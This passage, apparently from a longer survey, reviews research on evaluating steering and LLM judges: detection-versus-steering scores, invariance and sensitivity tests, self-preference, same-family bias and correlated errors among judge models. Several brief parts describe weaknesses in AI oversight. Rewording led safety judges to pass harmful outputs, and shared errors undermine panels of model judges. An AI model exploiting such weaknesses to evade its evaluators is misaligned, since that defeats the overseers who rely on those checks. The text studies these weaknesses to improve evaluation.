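For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on ten instructions. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to test it. This prevents them from picking a strength that happened to suit the test instructions, but it does not correct for the judge's biases, because the same judge scored both sets.

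The table shows average results for two Gemma 2 models. "Detection" is how often a method scores a text that contains the concept higher than one that doesn't, and "steering" is the overall score out of 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages, as in the formula for s | 0.942 | 0.239 |
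| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It detects concepts almost as well as any other method here, but is nearly useless for steering. Choosing an autoencoder feature that was better at detection did not improve steering either. So a description that accurately predicts when a feature is active may not predict what will happen when someone changes that feature. Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores measure only how well a description predicts when the feature is active.

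The low steering score for autoencoder features could mean that steering with them works badly, or that they steer the text towards something other than their descriptions, which the judge would mark as a failure. The overall score does not distinguish between these explanations, and the three component scores do so only partly. Wu and colleagues attribute some of the poor result to the descriptions. They also found that stronger steering always lowered the instruction score with every steering method, which a concept score alone would not show.

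### Losses that a sentiment score would miss

An answer can include the concept, stay on the subject and read well, and still be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by steering models while they answered 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models had to explain their reasoning before answering. The researchers tried 14 steering requests, such as "be funny", using Auto Steer, a commercial tool that chooses autoencoder features to match a short request. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each response matched the request and how coherent it was, on five-point scales. The researchers could score accuracy without a judge because the correct answers were known.

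| Model and method | Requested behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, request in prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, steering | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, request in prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, steering | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Steering came first on the behaviour score for both models, but compared with a prompt, it reduced accuracy by 20 percentage points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger one. Formatting may explain part of this loss, because the researchers counted a response as wrong if it had no answer in the required place. But they found that such responses were usually incoherent too.

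A coherence score would be a poor substitute for checking the answers. It correlated with accuracy at only about 0.30 across individual responses, and a fluent, well-organised explanation can still end with the wrong option.

Effects also varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. MMLU answers already sound professional, so steering towards that style changed little. The largest losses came from steering towards behaviours that exam answers normally lack. Humorous steering raised the smaller model's behaviour score from 1.0 to a high level, but its accuracy was 32.2% and its coherence 1.4.

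Sprejer and colleagues did not measure sentiment, but their request to be motivational and inspiring is close to asking for positive text. The larger model's accuracy with that steering was 36.3%. A sentiment classifier would probably have scored many of these responses as more positive than the unsteered ones, and its scores would not have reflected the wrong answers.

The study tested one tool at its default strength, so it does not show that all steering reduces performance this much. Braun and colleagues found little loss of quality at low strengths, and the same may be true of this tool. The behaviour scores are less certain than the accuracy figures, because GPT-4o-mini both wrote the scoring criteria and applied them, and no one compared its ratings with human ones.

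## Tests that change the property or leave it alone

Comparing an evaluator with human raters shows how well it does on the texts the systems happened to write. A researcher can instead edit a text, either changing the property being evaluated or preserving it, and check whether the evaluator's verdict changes as it should. Reordering the cold-soup review as "The waiter ignored us and the soup was cold" preserves its sentiment, so the verdict should not change. It should change if the researcher rewrites the review as "The soup was hot and the waiter looked after us", which reverses the sentiment.

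### Behavioural tests of sentiment classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts two tests from software engineering. An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the label, such as replacing one city with another. A directional expectation test makes an edit whose effect is known in advance. Neither test requires a human label for the original text, because each compares the same classifier's predictions before and after the edit.

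In November 2019, the researchers tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on tweets addressed to airlines. They also tested two research classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each system failed. In the first four rows, a failure means the label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. In the last two, it means the sentiment score moved in the wrong direction by more than 0.1.

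| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neutral words | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add a positive phrase | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

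Adding a phrase like "You are lame" made Google's score clearly more positive in about a third of cases. But the last two tests are easier to pass than they look. A classifier that gave every tweet the same score would have a failure rate of 0% in every row, because its score would never move in the wrong direction. BERT's 0.0% therefore does not show that its score responded to the insult.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested classifiers on simple sentences with known labels. These tests are harder to pass by leaving the prediction unchanged. For example, "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should be labelled positive or neutral. On such sentences, the three commercial services failed at least 90% of the time, BERT 84.8% and RoBERTa 7.2%. Yet BERT had correctly labelled 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation. An editor that reverses complaints this way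 would probably score low with that BERT classifier, while one that replaces "awful" with "lovely" would get full marks.

These services have changed since 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but the method found errors that ordinary benchmarks had missed. The Microsoft team had already tested its product on public and in-house benchmarks, but still found many new bugs in a session of about five hours with Ribeiro and colleagues.

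### Two numbers for one evaluator

Chen and colleagues, in their August 2026 preprint *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, apply the two conditions to LLM judges and give each its own number. Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on a text x, and Tx for the text after an edit T. Invariance S is the probability that the verdict survives an edit that preserves the target property. Construct sensitivity R is the probability that the verdict changes after a small edit that changes the property:

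$$S=\Pr\bigl[J(Tx)=J(x)\bigr]\ \text{for preserving edits},\qquad R=\Pr\bigl[J(Tx)\neq J(x)\bigr]\ \text{for changing edits}$$

If a classifier keeps its label on 90 of 100 reworded reviews and changes it on 70 of 100 reversed ones, S is 0.90 and R is 0.70.

Averaging the two scores hides why an evaluator fails. An evaluator that calls every review negative scores 1 on edits that leave the property alone and 0 on edits that change it. One whose verdict changes after every edit scores 0 and 1, and one that picks between two labels at random scores about 0.5 on both. All three average about 0.5.

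R is meaningful only alongside S, because an unstable evaluator will change some verdicts after any kind of edit. Subtracting the rate of unwanted changes, 1 − S, from R gives R + S − 1. This is Youden's J from the discussion of evaluator errors, applied to detecting changes instead of labels. It is 0 for all three useless evaluators.

Even a score of (1, 1) does not guarantee that a classifier is valid, because the formula for R counts any change of verdict. A classifier that always swapped "positive" and "negative" would score perfectly, so a researcher also has to check the direction of the change, as Ribeiro and colleagues did.

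Comparing two judges on R is fair only if they have about the same S. Many judges return a grade, and the researcher picks the cut-off that turns it into a verdict. Suppose judge A has an R of 0.30 with a strict cut-off and 0.55 with a lenient one, while judge B has 0.45 and 0.70. For both judges, S is 0.95 with the strict cut-off and 0.80 with the lenient one. Judge B is better with either cut-off. But if the researcher uses the lenient cut-off for A and the strict one for B, A will seem more sensitive, at 0.55 against 0.45. Chen and colleagues therefore collected grades from each judge and chose a cut-off that kept its S at 0.90 or above.

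### Seven judges and overstated claims

The target property in their experiment was whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. A claim can overreach in scope, by covering more cases, or in strength, by being more definite about the same cases. The examples below are invented variations on "In some adults, the drug may reduce back pain when taken daily". The last column gives R averaged over the seven judges.

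| Edit | Kind | Example | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | scope | "some adults" becomes "all adults" | 0.445 |
| Extend to a neighbouring domain | scope | "back pain" becomes "back and joint pain" | 0.445 |
| Turn one observation into a rule | scope | "reduced pain in the trial" becomes "reduces pain" | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | scope | "adults" becomes "people" | 0.299 |
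| Remove a condition | strength | "when taken daily" disappears | 0.379 |
| Add an intensifier | strength | "reduce" becomes "markedly reduce" | 0.235 |
| Remove a hedge | strength | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 0.210 |

If one model wrote the edits, decided which sentence overclaimed and then judged the edits, its blind spots would not show up as errors. Chen and colleagues had one model family write the edits and a second check that the facts, register and approximate length had stayed the same. Three people who did not know which sentence was the original then decided which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. The judges were models from other families.

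The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and on average two annotators agreed on 85% of them. By majority vote, they confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, but only 96 of the 190 meant to leave it alone.

Preserving the property was harder than changing it. When the generator had to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, it added phrases like "as is well known", which add a new claim. In the first batch, most annotators saw a difference in the claim in 67.4% of 46 such pairs. Filtering out these phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes the claim. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. S is therefore based on changes of format, register and clause order, and does not cover padding, which is known to bias judges.

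| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength | Same grade on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 68% |
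| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 97% |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 | |

On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits (S) and changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim overreach (R). S is high partly because the cut-offs were chosen to make it high, so the main finding is the low R at those cut-offs. The judges also changed their verdict after 5.5% of the harmless edits, so they changed it about 26 percentage points more often when an edit made a claim overreach.

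Part of the gap may come from the task. The annotators saw both sentences side by side, while the judges graded each sentence separately, which makes a missing "may" easier to overlook. A judge can also detect a small change and still give both sentences the same grade if the scale is coarse.

The judges were matched only approximately on S, so their order is less certain than the low average. GLM had only two usable cut-offs and ended up with an S of 0.979, compared with 0.906 for DeepSeek. The two judges with the highest S also have the lowest R, and a slightly more lenient cut-off might have brought them closer to the rest. Repeatability was a poor guide to sensitivity, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R but gave the same item the same grade only 41% of the time.

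### Scope and strength

The judges detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength, by 0.121 on average. The gap was positive for all seven judges, though it was only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 0.33 and decided beforehand to reject the idea if the gap was below 0.10. The average gap was above that threshold, but its 95% interval runs from 0.052 to 0.189, so the true gap could be below 0.10.

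Sentence length does not seem to explain the gap between scope and strength edits. Scope edits tended to lengthen sentences and strength edits to shorten them, but the gap remained at 0.149 among edits that lengthened a sentence and 0.073 among those that shortened it. The division into these two kinds is less secure, because removing a condition counts as a strength edit, yet the judges noticed it more often than two of the four scope edits. Regrouping the edits by whether they changed an explicit statement of scope or a word of modality or degree explained 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for the original grouping. Chen and colleagues found this alternative after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

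Several planned experiments had not been run when the preprint appeared. One would test whether running a judge repeatedly or combining several judges raises R as well as S. Another would ask models to be accurate and measure whether their claims become narrower in scope but stronger in tone. The preprint's conclusion describes this change as a result, although its experimental section lists it as unmeasured. Tests in other languages and with finer verdict scales are also missing. The results tables do not separate the four domains, so a reader cannot tell whether the low R holds in each.

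### Labels that surface features can predict

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring its agreement with a published set of labels. Chen and colleagues tested how much of that agreement a program could reach without reading for meaning. They trained simple predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. Each predictor received two responses to a prompt and had to pick the one marked as better in the label set. Random guessing would be right half the time.

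The best surface predictor was right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. The abstract attributes this range to five label sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has no pairs and so no comparable figure. To stop judges from benefiting from a preference for longer responses, RewardBench kept preferred responses no longer than rejected ones, so a rule that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

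A judge that agrees with 67% of the MT-Bench votes does no better than a program that uses only surface features. Agreement of 85% would be real evidence, but it should be compared with 67%, not 50%. The test does not show that any particular judge relies on length. The MT-Bench figure may be high because voters favoured longer answers for their length, or because those answers were more complete.

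For sentiment, the surface features must be chosen more carefully, because a predictor that sees five-character sequences can learn "awful", which is a good sign of a negative review. A baseline limited to length and punctuation is a fairer check. If it predicts the labels well, perhaps because the angry reviews in the set are longer, the set cannot be used to distinguish a good sentiment evaluator from one that measures length. Topic can provide a similar shortcut, as the link between products and sentiment did in the Amazon reviews.

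### Overclaiming, sentiment and earlier tests

A full reversal of sentiment usually replaces a word like "cold" or "rude", while removing a hedge takes away one small word and leaves a fluent sentence. An R of 0.319 for overclaiming therefore does not mean that judges miss two-thirds of sentiment changes. The judges that Wang and colleagues compared mostly reported too many flips on film reviews.

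Chen and colleagues did not test sentiment, but the result is most likely to carry over to partial edits. Changing "feels long" to "feels a bit long" softens a complaint with a small modifier, much like the hedges and intensifiers that the judges detected least. An evaluator could therefore have a high R for reversals and a low R for softened complaints. Testing this would require reviews with reworded, softened and reversed versions, human confirmation of each change, and separate R values for the softened and reversed versions.

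Their claim that work on judges had not measured sensitivity at all is true only in a narrow sense. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021), Sai, Dixit and colleagues had already tested 25 automatic measures of text quality across six tasks, using 34 types of edit. According to *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), they compared the change in each measure's score with the change a person would make. This test is stricter than R because the size of the change must also be right. The measures were not robust to many simple edits and often disagreed with people.

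Chen and colleagues do not discuss that work, but they credit a 2026 study of judges for images and text that used edits meant to change the verdict. Their experiment adds a test of LLM judges that reports both numbers together and relies on people to determine the direction of each change.

### A judge that answered a different question

An evaluator can also respond reliably to the wrong change. In *Hallucination as Context Drift*, Rodrigues (2026) studied teams of three language-model agents planning a trip: a planner, a booking agent and an adviser. Rodrigues deliberately put a wrong destination in the booking agent's instructions, such as Lisbon for a trip to Barcelona. In one condition, the agents exchanged only the messages the task required. In the other, each agent sent its full context to the rest.

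The June 2026 version of the paper reported that 49.2% of the agents' assertions were false without broadcasting and 65.8% with it. Rodrigues concluded that broadcasting had spread the booking agent's error to the whole team. In a revised experiment with Claude Haiku agents, the difference was larger, at 26.5 percentage points.

In the revised experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged whether an output contradicted any of six facts about the trip. It flagged outputs in which an agent repeated the wrong destination only to point out the error, as in "Booking has us flying to Lisbon, but our trip is to Barcelona". The study was about agents' false assertions, but the judge was detecting any mention of a wrong value.

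In October 2026, Rodrigues had three other judges, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, relabel the same outputs. This time they used separate labels for asserting a wrong value and for attributing it to someone else. The table shows the average share of the six facts that received each label.

| Score | No broadcast | Broadcast | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge: contradicts a fact | 28.9% | 55.4% | +26.5 |
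| New judges: wrong value asserted or attributed | 27.3% | 47.3% | +20.0 |
| New judges: wrong value only attributed | 14.8% | 36.9% | +22.0 |
| New judges: wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% | −2.1 |

The new judges found most of the original increase when they answered the same question as the original judge, but the increase disappeared when they answered the question the study was about (95% interval for the difference: −4.6 to +0.4 points). Of the 50 outputs that the planner and adviser produced under broadcasting, none asserted the wrong destination and 49 attributed it to another source, by majority label. Rodrigues withdrew the contamination claim.

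A reliability check would not have caught the judge's mistake of counting quoted errors. The June version reported substantial agreement between two judge calls (a kappa of 0.79), but two calls that both make this mistake will agree with each other. Controls for format, register and clause order would not have caught it either. The right test is to add a report of someone else's mistake, leave the agent's own claims unchanged, and check that the verdict stays the same.

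Sentiment classifiers can make the same error. Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentences such as "Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional", where the writer's own opinion should decide the label. The commercial services failed on 45% to 68% of such sentences, BERT on 39% and RoBERTa on 30%. A classifier could also mislabel an edited review such as "My friend called the soup awful, but I loved it".

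Rodrigues also tested whether the new score changes when errors are planted. The share of asserted wrong values was 0.5% in teams without planted errors and 12.5% in teams with planted errors and no broadcasting. This is a useful check, but 97% of the difference came from the booking agent, which was instructed to state the wrong values. The test does not show that the judges would notice if another agent came to believe them.

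Further runs in November 2026 left the small remaining effect unsettled. Rodrigues tried two Claude judges, each with six versions of the prompt and text, on the same Haiku trials. One of the twelve combinations showed a 2.5-point increase in asserted errors, and the others showed a decrease or no meaningful difference, although cut-off replies distorted some results. In 40 new trials per condition, broadcasting lowered asserted errors by 5.1 points if both judges had to agree on the label, and raised them by 1.6 points if one was enough. Both increases are far below the original 26.5 points. Every label still comes from a model, because nobody has yet labelled the 120 outputs that Rodrigues set aside for a human check.

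## Experiments in which models judge models

Rodrigues checked one LLM judge's labels with three judges from other companies. The value of such a check depends on how independent the new judges are of each other and of the model that wrote the text. Suppose model A edits the cold-soup review to make it positive. If A also judges the result, it may favour its own writing. If model B judges it, B may share A's mistakes, and both may label "The soup was lukewarm and the waiter was a bit slow" as positive. If A scores higher than another editor under judge B but lower under judge C, the published result depends on which judge the researcher picked.

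### Early measurements of self-preference

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the judge's confidence. The models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could identify its own with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at this recognition, self-preference increased or decreased accordingly.

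Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the study had no independent measure of which summary was better. Their indirect evidence of bias was that, for any two models, the shares of pairs in which each preferred its own summary added up to more than 100%, so in some pairs both must have preferred their own. But this can happen without self-preference. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's in 80% of pairs, GPT-4 judges perfectly, and Llama 2 chooses at random. GPT-4 then picks its own summary 80% of the time and Llama 2 picks its own 50% of the time, for a total of 130%. Llama 2's actual choices were not far from random, since it reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the order of the summaries changed.

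### Telling bias from a correct preference

When a task has checkable answers, researchers can tell whether a judge is right to choose its own output. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference.

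On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be high because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 95 of 100 cases and it chooses that answer in 93 of those 95. In the other 5 cases, it chooses its own wrong answer 4 times. It has then chosen its own answer 97 times and been right in 93 of them, or 96%, while failing in 80% of the cases where it should have chosen the other answer.

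Chen and colleagues also found that models that did well on a task tended to judge it well, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. A raw count of how often a model chooses its own output would therefore make the best judges look the most biased.

Even the 86% is not a measure of self-preference, because the judge might have missed the same error in anyone's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add the missing comparison. They replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and pair both with the same better answer. The excess is

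$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks the other model's wrong answer})$$

The table gives some of their results in percentage points. QuALITY is a multiple-choice reading test, and AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, for which "wrong" means the worse of two responses.

| Data | Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | −6.5 |
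| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5 | −7.6 |
| QuALITY | Llama 4 Scout | 35.3 | 6.5 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 6.8 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | 22.9 |

On QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to pick another model's wrong answer (36.5%) than its own (30.0%). Gemma 2 9B showed a large excess preference for its own answers on AlpacaEval, so some judges do have this bias.

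Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, but in their abstract they apply the same figure to the results that stayed significant. The average reduction across eleven of their results on QuALITY and AlpacaEval is 87%, which fits the introduction better.

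A weakness of this comparison is that it matches wrong answers without requiring them to be the same. On a multiple-choice question, a model found its own wrong option convincing but might reject the wrong option another model chose. Some of the excess may therefore come from the model repeating a belief rather than favoring its own text. A researcher could test this by having the judge evaluate two texts that argue for the same wrong option, only one of which it wrote.

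The standard of quality is also less reliable on open-ended tasks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting "gold judgments" from a judge's scores for its own responses. For AlpacaEval, those judgments were majority votes of three other language models, which can make the same mistakes as the judge being tested.

The comparison also affects how to assess one proposed remedy, which is to have the judge reason step by step before giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this made judges much less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that it reduced the excess. Both results can hold if reasoning helps a judge detect wrong answers regardless of who wrote them.

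Raw ratings from newer models also confound bias with quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges rated their own selections higher than those of other models. The gap was significant for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among others, but two judges rated their own selections significantly lower. Most judges gave high ratings to models that selected well, and two judges with poor discrimination inflated the raw gap. After adjusting for quality, the study found no significant self-preference on average, but judges varied widely, so a particular judge may still have the bias.

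### Preference for the same model family

A researcher who avoids self-judging may still use a judge from the generator's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this overlap in four families of open models. No model judged its own output. Every judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

A family's support is its average score, where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. If the judge chose different winners in the two orders, the pair counted as a tie. The last two columns are baselines for the same-family judge. The third column follows from the second because each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

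| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's support for other families | Other judges' support for this family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 |

Comparing the second column with the fourth holds the texts fixed and changes only the judge. Each of the four families gets more support from its own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average difference is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Comparing the second column with the third makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and the Yi judge unbiased. This is misleading because the other judges also gave high support to Qwen's texts and low support to Yi's.

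This comparison shows that same-family judges rate the same texts more favorably, but not which judges are right. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts for 248 comparisons to their statistical model, and the family effect barely changed. The human verdicts are a noisy standard, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 items.

Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. A judge gave each word or part of a word about twice the probability in text from its own family as in text from another family. Controlling for this difference reduced the effect by 61%, though the researchers treat that result as descriptive rather than causal.

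The order of the two responses mattered even more. Judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order changed, and Gemma reversed 78.8%. A judge choosing at random would reverse about half, so a higher rate means that position influenced its verdicts. Counting reversals as ties cancels this effect but also hides any family preference on those pairs, so the 6.7 points may be an underestimate.

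### Mistakes that different models share

Suppose three judges each mislabel 20% of edited reviews, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104$$

so the panel is wrong 10.4% of the time. If all three fail on the same reviews, it is wrong 20% of the time, and the extra judges add only cost. A panel can even be worse than one judge. If every error is shared by exactly two of the three, the majority is wrong on 30% of reviews.

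Agreement between judges is a poor measure of this danger, because two accurate judges agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that removes the agreement expected from accuracy:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct answer, and each question has k options, the agreement expected from two independent models is

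$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

Two sentiment judges that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of reviews if their errors were independent (c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84%, κ_p is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, halfway between independence and complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But Llama-3.1-70B did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, answering 51% correctly compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B.

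Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models within five bands of accuracy, leaving out pairs from the same developer. The mistakes of more accurate models were more similar. These are correlations, and they note that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a question wrongly.

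| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), for example, all 37 models failed the same 160 exam questions, sometimes with the same wrong answer. But errors caused by tempting options make a judge just as unreliable as errors caused by shared training data. The measure does not work for positive and negative labels, because two judges that both mislabel a review must give it the same wrong label. For sentiment, the useful figure is how often the judges are both wrong about the same review, which CAPA takes into account.

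Kim and colleagues then marked each model's answers by comparing them with a judge's answers. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and understated that of stronger ones. To see why in a simplified example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and no others. Both are wrong on the other 20 questions, and if they choose the same wrong option on 60% of them, the judge accepts 12 wrong answers and gives the model a score of 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. The judge rejects its 10 other correct answers and, at the same 60% rate, accepts 6 of its 10 wrong ones, for a score of 86, so the measured gap between the two models is 14 points instead of 30.

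### Eight judges on four datasets

A score can also change because a researcher replaces the judge with a newer or larger model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) examined this with four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2, using GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro as references. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the datasets' labels. LLMBar contains pairs designed to mislead a judge, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena contain human preferences, and Judge's Verdict contains three-level ratings of technical answers.

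| Dataset | Items | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

No judge was best on all four datasets. The largest Qwen model clearly beat the smallest on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena but scored slightly lower on the other two, by margins that could be due to chance. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, only the step from 1.7B to 4B was significant after correction for multiple tests, and only on two datasets. Upgrading the judge can therefore change a system's score without making the judge noticeably more accurate.

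More accurate judges were also less sensitive to irrelevant changes on LLMBar. Swapping the two responses changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. Length bias, measured with harmless padding, fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. Even the best of these judges needs to be run with the responses in both orders, because a change in more than a tenth of verdicts is enough to alter the ranking of systems with close scores.

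Yang and colleagues built panels by sampling the same judge several times. They estimated ρ, the correlation between the errors of two votes, and predicted each panel's accuracy from a model in which each item has its own error probability. The table shows that model's predictions for three judges that are each wrong 20% of the time.

| Error correlation ρ | Panel wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% |
| 0.3 | 16.4% |
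| 0.5 | 18.4% |
| 0.7 | 19.5% |
| 1 | 20.0% |

The measured correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3, which eliminated almost all of the possible gain. Predictions that accounted for ρ were typically within one percentage point of the panels' actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by about 8 or 9 points.

The paper illustrates the small gains with the smallest Qwen model, whose accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is an odd example because the model was right less than half the time, so independent votes would have lowered its accuracy, to about 44% with three votes.

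Letting judges debate produced much larger changes. When the 4B Qwen model debated with GLM-5.1, final accuracy rose 24.3 points from the opening round, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scores 90.0% alone, so the weaker model may have adopted its partner's verdicts. The program also treated unreadable first-round replies as votes for response A and kept no record of how often this happened, so some of the gain may be an artefact.

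### The assumptions behind model judges

Chehbouni and colleagues question four common assumptions about LLM judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, make evaluation scalable, and are cost-effective.

The first assumption fails if the human ratings are unsound, but that objection applies equally to any other evaluator validated against them. The evidence on capability is more specific to LLM judges. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judges applied a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt. In other work, small changes in wording led safety judges to pass up to 100% of harmful outputs. Judges can also explain their scores, but the studies the paper reviews checked whether those explanations were coherent or stable, not whether they gave the actual reasons for the scores.

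They are concerned about scale because related models increasingly write the training data, provide the training signal and judge the result. A model family's preferences can then pass from the judge into the system under test without showing up in the judge's score. They accept that LLM judges are generally cheaper than people, but object that the price leaves out energy use and the effect on the people who used to do the rating.

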